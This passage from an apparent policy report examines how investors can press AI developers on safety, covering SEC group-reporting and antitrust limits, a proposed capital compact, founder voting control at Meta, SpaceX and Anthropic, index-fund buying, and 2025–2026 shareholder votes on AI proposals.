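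On 7 October 2026 the SEC published a report on how members of the investor coalition Climate Action 100+ behaved before Exxon's 2021 board election, in which a small hedge fund won seats. The SEC brought no charges against the Big Three but warned that such conduct could put 13G status at risk, according to *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign* (Almazora, 2026). Mayer Brown's *SEC Investigative Report Addresses Possible Schedule 13D Reporting Obligations* (2026) recounts that the coalition had "flagged" votes that matched its goals, and that people connected with it had used bad publicity, phone calls and meetings to influence members' votes.

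In its Section 21(a) report on investor coalitions, the SEC takes the view that flagging votes and pressing members to conform can be evidence of an implied agreement, even if the members have formally denied being a group. The report is guidance, not a binding rule, but Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026) notes that the same analysis applies to any similar organisation. That would include a coalition on AI safety. Its members could probably share research about a vote, but also organising bad publicity for a member that voted the other way would be risky.

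Investors have more freedom to act together when they are buying new shares. In November 2026 the SEC's staff said that investors who jointly negotiate the terms of a share issue don't become a group just by doing so, if each decides independently whether to take part. They could ask for audit rights during those talks, although a wider plan to vote together afterwards could still make them a group.

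### What changed in managers' meetings

Some investors stopped or reduced their meetings with companies after the February 2025 guidance, at least for a while. Mondaq's *New Schedule 13D And 13G CFIs Aim To Clarify The Impact* reports that they adapted by sending agendas in advance and opening with disclaimers about the meeting's purpose. Cleary Gottlieb's *New SEC Staff Guidance on “Passive Investor” Status for Schedule 13G* (2025) had predicted that companies would feel less pressure from large institutions and learn less from their feedback.

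Vanguard's settlement goes further than the SEC's guidance. At or before the start of every meeting, Vanguard's stewardship staff must tell the company that the funds don't intend to influence its strategy, and that support for a director doesn't depend on any action they discuss. They must also say that they can't discuss how they intend to vote. Vanguard may still ask a developer's executives probing questions about safety tests, but it won't tell them in advance that a poor answer could lose a director votes.

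Since September 2026, the SEC's staff has been less likely to treat a meeting as an attempt to influence control if the company requested it, and an investor can ask a company to clarify its public statements without losing eligibility to file Schedule 13G. A developer whose directors want shareholder support for a slower release can therefore invite asset managers to meet, but a developer that doesn't want their advice doesn't have to invite them.

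### Which requests carry the most legal risk

Antitrust risk depends mainly on what investors ask for, and on whether each developer remains free to decide for itself.

| Request, from safest to riskiest | Antitrust risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the results of completed safety tests | Low | Asking for release dates or planned computing capacity |
| Have independent experts audit each major model | Low | Giving one auditor power to block every developer's releases |
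| Adopt a safety standard, with each developer deciding alone | Moderate | Telling each developer that its rivals have agreed |
| Pause if rivals also pause | High | Carrying promises from one developer to another |
| Follow a shared release schedule | Very high | It is already an agreement about output |

The risk of losing 13G status depends more on how hard an investor pushes than on what it asks for. A manager could lose the short form by threatening directors over a missing safety report, but might keep it if it calmly explained the case for a pause.

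Requests for a common standard need the most care, because investors can create an agreement between developers even if the developers never speak to each other. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight as recipients. The Supreme Court allowed the inference that the distributors had conspired with one another, since each knew that the others had received the demands and that the plan would work only if all of them took part. Investors who sent every developer a letter proposing the same three-month pause would run a similar risk. If a court found that the developers had agreed through the investors to limit output, it might apply the per se rule that Kernodle declined to use.

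Under antitrust law, a pause that depends on a developer's own test results is much safer than one that depends on what rivals do. A developer can promise not to release any model that fails a specified test, and competitors can copy the promise because they think it wise. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hope this kind of commitment would lead rivals to slow down. It is much less safe legally if companies use public announcements to negotiate with one another.

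Developers also fear antitrust liability if they work together directly. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, writes that leading laboratories want to cooperate to prevent a catastrophe and that policymakers already have the tools to address this fear. One tool is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department says whether it would currently challenge a plan. General guidance is thin, because the antitrust agencies have withdrawn their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors and, as the Mercatus Center notes, did not ask for comments on whether to replace them until February 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the department's antitrust division said he wanted America to be a giant in AI but didn't want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

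Investors who want every developer to slow down can lawfully ask a government to require it. American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying, even by competitors seeking a law that would restrict competition. A coalition could therefore campaign for a mandatory testing period that it couldn't safely arrange by private agreement.

### Sustainability agreements in Europe and Britain

Competition law in the European Union and Britain gives agreements with a public benefit a clearer route to approval. In both, an agreement that restricts competition can be exempt if it improves products or production, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

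The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on sustainability agreements, which defines sustainability broadly enough to cover human rights and resilient infrastructure. An agreement on AI safety might therefore qualify, though the guidelines were not written with one in mind. A voluntary standard is unlikely to raise concerns if the process is open, companies remain free to set themselves stricter rules, and they exchange no unnecessary commercial information. The standard must also not cause a significant rise in price or loss of quality, unless the participants' combined market share is 20% or less. The leading AI developers together would exceed that share, so they would have to show that any effect on price or quality was not significant.

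Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in 2023 that covers only environmental agreements. For agreements that fight climate change, the authority counts benefits to all British consumers, not just those who buy the products concerned. That concession doesn't cover AI safety agreements, which would have to meet the ordinary conditions for exemption.

Higher returns on an investor's other shares would not count as the benefit in either system. The parties would have to show a gain for consumers, such as safer models, and explain why each developer couldn't have provided it alone. A voluntary audit standard might pass, but a shared release schedule would be much harder to justify because the developers would have to show that nothing less restrictive would work.

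### Friedman's capital compact

Friedman proposes a "capital compact" among asset owners. Members would agree on measures to track, such as whether a company has independent safety audits and keeps people in charge of critical decisions, and would require their asset managers to report on them. A neutral nonprofit would combine the data and publish anonymous benchmarks. Companies in high-risk fields would also have to pass independent audits and follow risk-management rules to get members' capital.

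Friedman says the nonprofit carries "no antitrust risk" because its members would share disclosures and benchmarks but would not coordinate decisions about their portfolios. He compares it with the Insurance Services Office, which American insurers created in 1971 to pool data on losses.

The benchmarking would carry little risk if it covered completed tests and past failures. But the proposal also makes capital conditional on standards the members have agreed on, which is a coordinated decision about their portfolios that a plaintiff could call a boycott. Kernodle had to infer an agreement between the coal investors from their behavior, whereas a compact would put the agreement in writing. The plaintiff would still have to show that the agreement harmed competition. A requirement to commission audits might well survive that test, but a requirement to delay releases would be much harder to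 defend.

Friedman's claims about scale also weaken his claim about antitrust risk. He wants a "critical mass" of owners to join and says that only large asset owners can impose the necessary limits. The more accurate that is, the easier it is to show that those who join have the power to harm competition.

ISO's history doesn't support the claim of no risk either. Nineteen states sued ISO, insurers and reinsurers (firms that insure insurers), even though American insurers have a partial exemption from antitrust law that investors in AI lack. In 1993 the Supreme Court let part of the case proceed as a boycott claim, because reinsurers had allegedly withheld cover to force changes in the terms of ordinary policies. Investors would be doing something uncomfortably similar if they jointly withheld capital to force changes in how developers test their models.

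The compact could also make its members a group under securities law. An agreement to sell a listed developer's shares if the developer failed an audit would concern the disposal of those shares, so members who together owned more than 5% of them would probably have to report as one holder. Until 2031, Vanguard also couldn't threaten to sell its US index funds' shares in a developer to put pressure on it, even if a pension fund in the compact demanded it.

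Friedman could remove much of the risk by dropping the joint condition on capital. The nonprofit could publish its benchmarks, and each fund could decide alone which developers to invest in and what to ask of them. Members could then ignore a bad result, so the compact would have much less power over a developer with other sources of money.

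## How much power outside shareholders have at each AI developer

A pension fund that never joins a compact still has the ordinary rights of a shareholder, but those rights give it far more power at some developers than at others. Outside shareholders can outvote management at Microsoft and Amazon, but at Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic they would lose even if they all voted together.

### What each tool can compel

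Shareholders have six main tools, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Tool | What it can compel | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Nothing | The company can decline to meet |
| Public letter | Nothing | It works only through publicity |
| Shareholder proposal | Usually just a count of votes | The board can ignore the result |
| Vote against directors | Sometimes an offer to resign | A founder may control the election |
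| Refusal of new capital | Better terms, if the company needs the money | Other investors may buy instead |
| Lawsuit | Damages, documents or a court order | Directors usually win, and some companies set a high minimum stake |

Most shareholder proposals are "precatory", meaning they express a preference but don't bind management, according to National Law Review. Delaware law leaves directors to run the business. Shareholders of a Delaware company can pass a binding bylaw about how the board reaches decisions, such as a requirement to hear from a safety committee, but they can't use a bylaw to make the decision themselves. Boards still often act on advisory proposals that win a majority, because directors who ignore them may lose votes at the next election.

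At many large companies, a director who fails to win a majority has to offer to resign, but the rest of the board can reject the offer. To be sure of replacing a director, investors have to nominate a rival and win. Vanguard's settlement in the coal case keeps it from nominating rivals until 2031.

Only a court can order a board to do something that the controlling shareholder opposes. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing in November 2026 made it much easier to sue over its directors' duty to balance, because holders of $2 million of its stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price, can now do so. SpaceX, a Texas company, requires shareholders to hold at least 3% of its stock to sue on its behalf, the highest threshold the state allows. That stake was worth about $52 billion at the valuation reported before its listing, according to Amuse on X's *Why SpaceX's S-1 Is the Century's Most Important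 Corporate Document*, a newsletter article that approves of the limit.

### How a proposal reaches a vote

Since 1942, the SEC's Rule 14a-8 and its predecessor have let small shareholders put proposals to all the others. A company must include an eligible proposal in its proxy statement (the document that shareholders receive before a meeting) and on its voting card if the proposer owns enough of its shares. The minimum ranges from $2,000 to $25,000, depending on how long the proposer has held them. Because the company distributes the proposal, the shareholder doesn't have to pay for a separate mailing (Mondaq, *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*, 2026). A company may exclude a proposal on certain grounds, including that it concerns "ordinary business", and a developer could well argue that testing its models is ordinary business.

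Companies used to ask the SEC's staff whether they could exclude a shareholder proposal, and both sides normally treated the answer as final. In November 2025 the staff stopped judging almost all of these requests. If a company stated that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, the staff sent a letter of no objection, which A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares to a rubber stamp. In August 2026 the staff stopped replying, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026). A company must still notify the SEC that it is excluding a proposal, but a shareholder who objects now has to go to court.

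Companies still put most shareholder proposals to a vote after the change. Of the 627 proposals submitted in the 2026 season, 398, or 63.5%, reached a vote, compared with 60% the year before. But shareholders submitted 19% fewer proposals. Social proposals fell from 209 to 141 and environmental ones from 110 to 75. A&O Shearman thinks these declines may reflect proponents' fear of exclusion. If so, the change kept some proposals off the ballot by deterring shareholders from submitting them.

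Six exclusions of shareholder proposals led to lawsuits, which had been rare for half a century. Three settled, two went essentially in the companies' favor and one went in the shareholder's. New York pension funds sued AT&T for leaving out a proposal on workforce diversity data, and AT&T soon agreed to include it. A large pension fund can afford to sue, but a small campaign group may not be able to. Companies that exclude proposals also risk lower support for their directors, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026).

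In September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, arguing that the rule exceeds the agency's authority and intrudes on state law. The comment period ended on 20 November. BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers adoption likely, because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, but expects strong opposition and perhaps lawsuits. The existing rule will probably still apply in the 2027 proxy season.

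Without the rule, a shareholder could still present a proposal at the meeting, but would usually have to prepare and send out separate voting materials. The SEC also wants to let companies use the proxies they receive to vote on proposals they left off the proxy card. At present, a proponent can prevent this by soliciting enough shareholders. Under the SEC's change, each shareholder would have to tick a box to stop the company from voting their shares, so anyone who overlooked the box would in effect side with management. The agency also proposes to end the official notices that investors use to publish letters urging others to vote a certain way.

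State law would then matter much more. Texas lets a company require a shareholder who submits a proposal to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the shares, hold it for six months, and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. SpaceX has adopted these requirements. Its founder, Elon Musk, has about 85% of the votes, so nobody could meet the last requirement without soliciting him.

Delaware companies may gain a different way to keep shareholder proposals off the ballot. In October 2025 the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, questioned whether Delaware law allows advisory proposals. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* reports that Atkins had "high confidence" that the SEC's staff would let companies exclude them on that ground if a lawyer's opinion supported it. No company asked the staff for such an exclusion in the following proxy season.

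### The order on proxy advisers

A proposal that reaches the ballot still needs votes, and many institutions rely on two proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, which together have over 90% of the market. In an order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the SEC to consider regulating them as investment advisers and the FTC to look for antitrust violations. In August 2026 the Justice Department withdrew a 1987 letter that had given ISS some reassurance about antitrust law. A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) also reports that courts have temporarily blocked laws in Texas, Kansas, Indiana and Oklahoma that require disclosures when an adviser opposes management.

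The order leaves every proposal on the ballot, but it will likely make advisers more reluctant to recommend those that management opposes, especially if the reason could look political.

Glass Lewis plans to stop giving a single set of recommendations in September 2027. Clients will instead choose among four perspectives, one of which covers sustainability risks that could become financially important "across portfolios", as Mondaq's *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model* (2026) reports. That perspective is close to a universal owner's voting policy, but a campaign will no longer be able to win over all Glass Lewis clients with one favorable recommendation.

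### Who controls the votes

| Company | Share classes | Who has the majority | What outside shareholders can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | A: one vote; B: ten; C: none | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together, narrowly | Nothing that both founders oppose |
| Meta | A: one vote; B: ten | Mark Zuckerberg, about 60% | Nothing that Zuckerberg opposes |
| Microsoft | One class, one vote each | Nobody | Director elections and proposals |
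| Amazon | One class, one vote each | Nobody; Jeff Bezos has under a tenth | Director elections and proposals |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | A: one vote; B: ten | Musk, about 85% | Nothing that Musk opposes |
| Anthropic | A: one vote; F: 50.1% of general votes; T: most board seats; E: limited votes; N: none | The founders on general matters; a trust on most board seats | Nothing that the founders oppose |
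| OpenAI | Not publicly traded | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the board | Index funds have no direct vote |

Zuckerberg owns only about 13% of Meta, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). Alphabet is the borderline case because outside shareholders could decide a vote if its two founders disagreed or sold enough of their Class B shares.

Musk controls SpaceX through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and through special rights reserved for Class B holders. He owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B when the company published its filing (investingLive, 2026). In a letter to the company, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that Class B holders elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists. Musk could therefore sell most of his Class B shares, lose his majority of the total vote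 and still choose most of the board. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman.

Anthropic divides control between its founders and a trust. The seven co-founders own a separate company that holds a single Class F share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters but no claim on profits. Class A shareholders together have the other 49.9%. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share. The founders also have about 1.7 billion Class A shares, counting some options, according to Financial Express. That is about a tenth of the company and would raise their total to roughly 55% of the votes.

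The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, holds the Class T share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote for the remaining seats, so outside shareholders can't elect any director unless the founders agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

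The founders' control can lapse. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition begins if fewer than three of them remain in their company for 90 days in a row. When the transition ends, Anthropic cancels the Class F share without payment. Class A shareholders would then control general votes, but the trust would still elect most of the board.

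This kind of control can help or hurt an investor who wants caution, depending on how the people who hold it use it. Anthropic's shareholders couldn't remove directors for delaying a model, even if the company's share price fell, or for releasing one too early.

OpenAI's shares are still not publicly traded. The company filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, and said "it may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO, the latest in a stream of possible AI mega-sales*). Because the filing is confidential, it is also unclear how many votes public shareholders would get.

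### The support a proposal needs

Suppose a proposal passes if it gets more than half of the votes cast. A founder controls a fraction *f* of all the votes and opposes it, and everyone votes. The fraction of outside votes that the proposal needs is then more than

1 / (2(1 − *f*)).

At Meta, *f* is about 0.6, so a proposal would need 125% of the outside votes and fails even if every other shareholder supports it. If Meta gave each share one vote, Zuckerberg would have 13% of the votes and the requirement would fall to about 57%, which is difficult but possible. When a founder holds 40% of the votes, the requirement is 83%, and it rises to 92% if outside shareholders cast only four fifths of their votes, as is likely.

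For the same reason, published results understate outside shareholders' support for a proposal. If half of Meta's outside votes favor a proposal, the official count is 20%. A count of 36% means nine in ten outside votes were in favor. At SpaceX, a proposal with unanimous outside support would get only about 15%, which a newspaper could easily report as a heavy defeat.

### Index funds that have to buy

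At a company whose founder can't be outvoted, refusing to supply money looks more promising than voting. Anthropic and SpaceX needed buyers for their shares whatever their charters said about control. But funds that track an index generally buy the shares it adds, and in 2026 the index providers Nasdaq and FTSE Russell changed their rules to admit very large new listings sooner. Indexes had previously waited weeks or months.

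| Event | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Shares begin trading | June 2026 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entry to the Russell 1000 | About a week later | Expected after trading on 11 December |
| Entry to the Nasdaq-100 | Less than a month after listing | 21 December |

Wang (2026) explains in *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indices* that funds tracking an index generally have to buy a company's shares when the company joins the index. More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets track the Nasdaq-100 alone. Before Anthropic's listing, the research firm Intropic estimated that index funds would buy shares equal to about 28% of those on offer, worth roughly $19 billion.

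Index funds mostly buy these shares from other investors after the listing, so their money helps the developer but doesn't go straight to it. Hedge funds buy early because they know index funds will have to buy later, which Khaleej Times' *From SpaceX to Anthropic, markets have a new playbook for mega-share debuts* (2026) describes as a major influence on the price. A pension fund could turn down Anthropic's offering on 19 November and still own the shares a month later through its Nasdaq-100 fund.

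Neuberger's *Passive in Name Only* objects that the index providers made an active investment decision when they relaxed their usual requirements on profits and publicly traded shares, and that no fiduciary took responsibility for it. Neuberger sells actively managed funds, so it benefits if investors distrust indexes. Still, a pension fund that wants to withhold money from a developer now has to choose its index carefully or ask its manager for a portfolio that leaves the developer out.

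### Warnings before the listings

SOC Investment Group, which works with union-sponsored pension funds, tried to slow the listings by writing letters. In June 2026 it urged investors to be cautious about SpaceX. On 21 October it asked Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, three of Anthropic's underwriters (the banks that sell the shares), to postpone the offering. On 10 November it urged prospective investors to be cautious about Anthropic. The group's *Artificial Intelligence* describes these letters as critiques of the companies' operations and governance.

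Anthropic published its filing five days after the letters to the banks and listed on 19 November. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each but sold 980 million at $83, raising about $81 billion before the underwriters took up extra shares. The stock opened at $111.50, 34% above the sale price, and closed at around $97, according to NDTV Profit (2026). SpaceX also kept its voting structure after CalPERS, California's big public pension fund, and New York officials objected to it in a letter that Fortune (2026) reported.

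These letters may have kept some pension funds away, but there were clearly enough other buyers. An organised refusal to buy might have had more effect than a warning, but it would have carried the same antitrust risks as a capital compact. Anthropic was also well placed to ignore its critics because, by Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the offering.

He also puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company may need to raise money again. Lenders and buyers of new shares could then ask for audit rights as part of the deal. They would have the most influence after AI shares fell, when few others wanted to buy.

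### Pressure through Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia

The large technology companies that finance the laboratories also sell them chips and computing power. Microsoft has invested $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, and Amazon and Nvidia have also invested, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026). Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, in which Google also has a large stake. Nvidia, Microsoft and Google took part in a $26 billion private sale of shares alongside Anthropic's listing.

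Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia each have one vote per share and no controlling shareholder. An index fund manager that can't win a vote at Anthropic might therefore help pass a proposal at Amazon asking the company to use its influence over Anthropic. Alphabet is a weaker route because its founders can block such a proposal.

Anthropic's strategic partners have more power as suppliers than as shareholders, because they mainly hold Class N shares, which have no vote. Anthropic's filing lists computing contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and others totaling roughly $637 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A supplier could require independent safety tests in its next contract and refuse to run a new model that had not passed them.

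The suppliers have strong reasons not to do this. They earn more when laboratories train and release models faster, and they also gain when their stakes in the laboratories rise in value. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a Fortune report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent gains in AI profit came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic holdings. A laboratory could also switch suppliers. OpenAI has renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft so that it can work with Amazon and Google, and Anthropic buys computing power from SpaceXAI, a rival developer. Nvidia would be the hardest supplier to replace, but refusing to sell chips would invite antitrust complaints, especially if Nvidia acted with other suppliers.

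A shareholder pressing a supplier, like one pressing a developer, would do best to cite a risk to the company itself. For example, an accident at OpenAI would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake and damage Microsoft products that depend on OpenAI's models.

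## What investors have asked of AI developers, and how the votes went

Investors have mostly asked AI companies to publish information and to make someone on the board responsible for AI. A few have also asked for independent audits. Of 17 AI proposals at Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft in 2025 and 2026, none asked a company to delay a model's release.

### What the policies cover

Norges Bank Investment Management (Norges), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and the British manager Legal & General (L&G) both published their expectations on AI in 2023. Railpen included its own in its 2025 voting policy. Majority Action compares these expectations with the policies of San Francisco's and Vermont's pension funds, the first American public funds to address AI in their voting rules.

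| Investor | Harm it considers | What it wants from companies |
|---|---|---|
| Norges | To business, people and society | Independent verification, regular audits, extra controls on the most dangerous systems |
| L&G | To the business, customers and human rights | A named director or committee, yearly board training, outside assessments of high-risk systems |
| Railpen | To society as well as the company | Board expertise, risk management and openness in proportion to the risk |
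| San Francisco | To the company's shareholders | Ethical rules for AI, and disclosure of how the board oversees it and stays informed |
| Vermont | To the company's long-term value | The same disclosure, plus how the board deals with bias, fairness and transparency |

Majority Action describes Railpen's policy as treating AI as a risk to the whole system, and the two American policies as treating it as a risk to individual companies. Norges's policy also treats AI as a risk to the whole system. L&G's policy is harder to classify because its yearly board training covers risks to the business, while its product assessments have to cover human rights and the company's clients.

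Even Railpen's policy differs from a universal owner's, because the risks to society it lists are not always risks to a portfolio. It lists discrimination, misinformation, privacy violations, emissions and job losses, but job losses can raise profits. It omits cyberattacks that spread through a shared supplier, which could damage the whole portfolio.

Norges comes closest to asking for restraint. It wants additional controls on systems that could pose "particularly severe risks" to people, society or business. A developer could comply by delaying a model's release until the controls worked, but Norges doesn't ask for that.

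The voting rules also apply only after harm has occurred. San Francisco's fund looks for material harm to shareholders, while Railpen looks for serious harm to society. If a developer's model shut down hospitals and power companies but the developer's share price stayed steady, only Railpen's policy would support a vote against the directors.

### The largest American managers

The largest American asset managers leave AI out of their voting policies, and Majority Action found that they have no public framework for reducing AI risks in their portfolios. They may still consider AI. BlackRock, for example, could raise it in a private meeting or vote against a director under a general rule on risk oversight. But a developer can't learn from these policies how poor its safety would have to be before it lost votes.

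Some public pension funds have been more active, mainly by asking questions. In 2025 CalSTRS, which invests for California's teachers, spoke to executives at 18 companies about AI's effects on workers in industries such as retail, restaurants and healthcare. Connecticut's fund is asking companies how they use AI and how it affects jobs. Neither campaign concerns the testing of new models.

The investment manager Federated Hermes includes AI safety among its five themes but concentrates on small and medium-sized companies that build AI into business software, partly because their executives are easier to reach. This approach makes sense for harms that depend on how companies use a model, but companies that buy access to a model have little control over when its developer releases the next one.

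AI systems may soon cast some shareholder votes on AI. JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have announced that they are replacing proxy advisers with internal AI systems. Majority Action warns that systems trained on past votes and ordinary financial measures may handle market-wide risk badly. The largest asset managers have mostly voted with management, so a system trained on those votes would probably do the same.

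### Votes at four companies

Shareholders of American companies voted on 18 AI-related proposals in the 2025 season, according to Majority Action. Eight of them won more than 20% of the independent vote, and five won more than 30%.

The table shows the main AI proposals at the four large technology companies. The last column gives estimated support among shareholders other than founders and insiders.

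| Meeting | Subject of the proposal | Total support | Support without insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2025 | Data used to train AI | 12.3% | About 38% |
| Alphabet 2025 | AI-driven advertising and human rights | 14.3% | About 43% |
| Alphabet 2025 | Discrimination in generative AI | 0.5% | About 1% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Data used to train AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Misinformation generated by AI | 9.3% | 29% |
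| Alphabet 2026 | Customer data, including government use of AI | 6.0% | 19% |
| Alphabet 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11% |
| Alphabet 2026 | Water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% |
| Meta 2025 | Data used to train AI | 9.9% | 25–29% |
| Meta 2026 | Data used to train AI | 10.2% | 26–29% |
| Amazon 2025 | Data used to train AI | 10.8% | About 12% |
| Microsoft 2025 | Customers' misuse of AI and cloud services | 26.3% | About the same |
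| Microsoft 2025 | Data used to train AI | 13.4% | About the same |
| Microsoft 2025 | AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | About the same |
| Microsoft 2025 | Censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | About the same |

Microsoft's figures are the final counts that Microsoft (2025) published, and Meta's 2026 figures come from *Meta AGM Results*. The 2025 figures for Meta and Amazon come from PRI, the UN-backed investor network, in its *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and a matching entry for Amazon. Alphabet's 2025 vote counts come from TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*.

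Alphabet doesn't publish its voting results by share class, so *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of company-filing data, assumes that every Class B share voted with the board and subtracts those votes. It calls this method conservative, but the assumption produces the highest outside support that the results allow. Directors and officers hold about 92% of Class B. If the owners of the other 8% didn't vote, outside support for the 2026 proposal for a report on training data was about 32%, not 38%.

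The other estimates are rougher. The 2025 Alphabet estimates use the 2026 number of Class B shares. The Meta estimates assume that Zuckerberg cast 60% of all possible votes against the proposal and that other shareholders cast 80% to 100% of theirs.

The proposal on training data went to a vote at all four companies. At Amazon, Meta and Alphabet, it asked for a yearly report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI, including risks to public welfare. Total support was similar, at 10–13%, but support among outside shareholders was about three times as high at Alphabet as at Amazon or Microsoft, where no founder controls the vote. Shareholders may have had more serious doubts about Alphabet, or investment managers may find it easier to oppose the board when founders control the result. If the second explanation is right, the high outside percentages at Alphabet and Meta overstate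 the support the proposal would get if outside votes could decide the result.

A request for a report also won more support than a request to change the board's duties. At Alphabet, the proposal to write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter won only 11% of the outside vote. The board had said that it already had a new risk and compliance committee, which may have satisfied some investors.

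Support varied among proposals from conservative groups, so the sponsors' politics don't fully explain the results. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the 2026 training-data proposal at Alphabet, which won more votes than any other AI proposal that day. Proposals from other conservative groups on viewpoint diversity and content moderation got less than 1%, even when the insiders' votes are excluded.

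Founder control can also keep a proposal off later ballots. Under the SEC's current rule, a company may exclude a proposal if shareholders have voted on the same subject twice in five years and gave it less than 15% of the vote the last time. According to the analysis of Alphabet's vote, the training-data proposal should qualify for 2027, but that prediction assumes the 15% test applies only after three votes. The proposal received 12.3% and then 12.2%, so Alphabet could probably exclude it, even though about a third of outside votes supported it. Meta could do the same.

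Nothing on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet and Amazon or the 2025 ballot at Microsoft mentioned catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Amazon's shareholders had voted on two AI proposals in 2025, but Boardroom Alpha's *Amazon Com Inc* lists none on AI governance in 2026. The closest proposal was a request for more reporting on how data centers affect Amazon's climate commitments. Some investors campaigned against Amazon directors that year because the board had omitted certain shareholder proposals, according to PRI's *Amazon Vote on Directors (Patricia Stonesifer)* (2026).

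### Misuse by governments

The proposals on misuse come closest to asking for limits on AI. In Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), the sponsors of a Microsoft proposal ask whether the company can stop customers, such as armed forces, from using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. The proposal won 26% of the vote in 2025, and shareholders will vote on it again on 8 December 2026. Its sponsors now hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before. One of them, a Catholic congregation, says a similar proposal at the software company Palantir won 56% of the votes not held by insiders.

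Alphabet's shareholders voted on a related request in June 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* that more than 40 investors supported the proposal, which called for a report on how gaps in Alphabet's governance could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship, profiling or targeting. The proposal cited Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The investors wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its AI, and whether it would step in if it found misuse.

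Norges announced before the meeting that it would vote for the report. The proposal still got 6% of the total vote and at most 19% of the vote excluding insiders.

The investors behind the proposal managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. They held roughly 6 million shares and the proposal received 744 million votes, so nearly all of its support came from other shareholders. If Norges owned 1.5% of the Class A shares, in line with its average stake in listed companies, it supplied around 87 million of those votes.

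One member of the group argued that students were refusing to work for Alphabet, which would make it harder to hire the best people. This is a risk to Alphabet itself, so a director can act on it under the single-firm model.

### What the totals reveal about the Big Three

Some totals are low enough to limit how much support the Big Three could have given. They cast about a quarter of the votes at a typical large American company. If that was true at Amazon in 2025, at most 43% of their votes went to the training-data report, even if nobody else supported it. BlackRock had about 355 million votes at Alphabet in 2026, but the water proposal received only 185 million, so BlackRock can't have cast all its votes for it.

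It is harder to infer how the Big Three voted when a proposal received more support. The 26% vote for the proposal on misuse at Microsoft could have included one or two of them, or none. State Street supported about 15.6% of social proposals in 2025, compared with 38.5% for Northern Trust, another large manager, according to Georgeson's *2025 investor voting report*. State Street therefore probably opposed most AI proposals.

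### Investors with $11 trillion

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a nonprofit that ranks companies on their social and environmental conduct, runs the largest joint campaign on AI. The campaign began in 2022 with 32 investors, who asked 44 technology companies to publish their principles for ethical AI. By November 2025 it had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion under management, according to the alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). The asset managers Amundi, Candriam, Fidelity International and Boston Common lead the investor group. Fourteen civil society groups also take part.

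Nineteen of the first 44 companies published AI principles during the campaign's first phase. Since 2024 the coalition has wanted to know what companies do about their principles, and it now asks for four things:

- published principles for developing, using or buying AI
- strong governance and oversight
- evidence of how the company applies its principles to particular products
- assessments of AI's impact, especially on human rights

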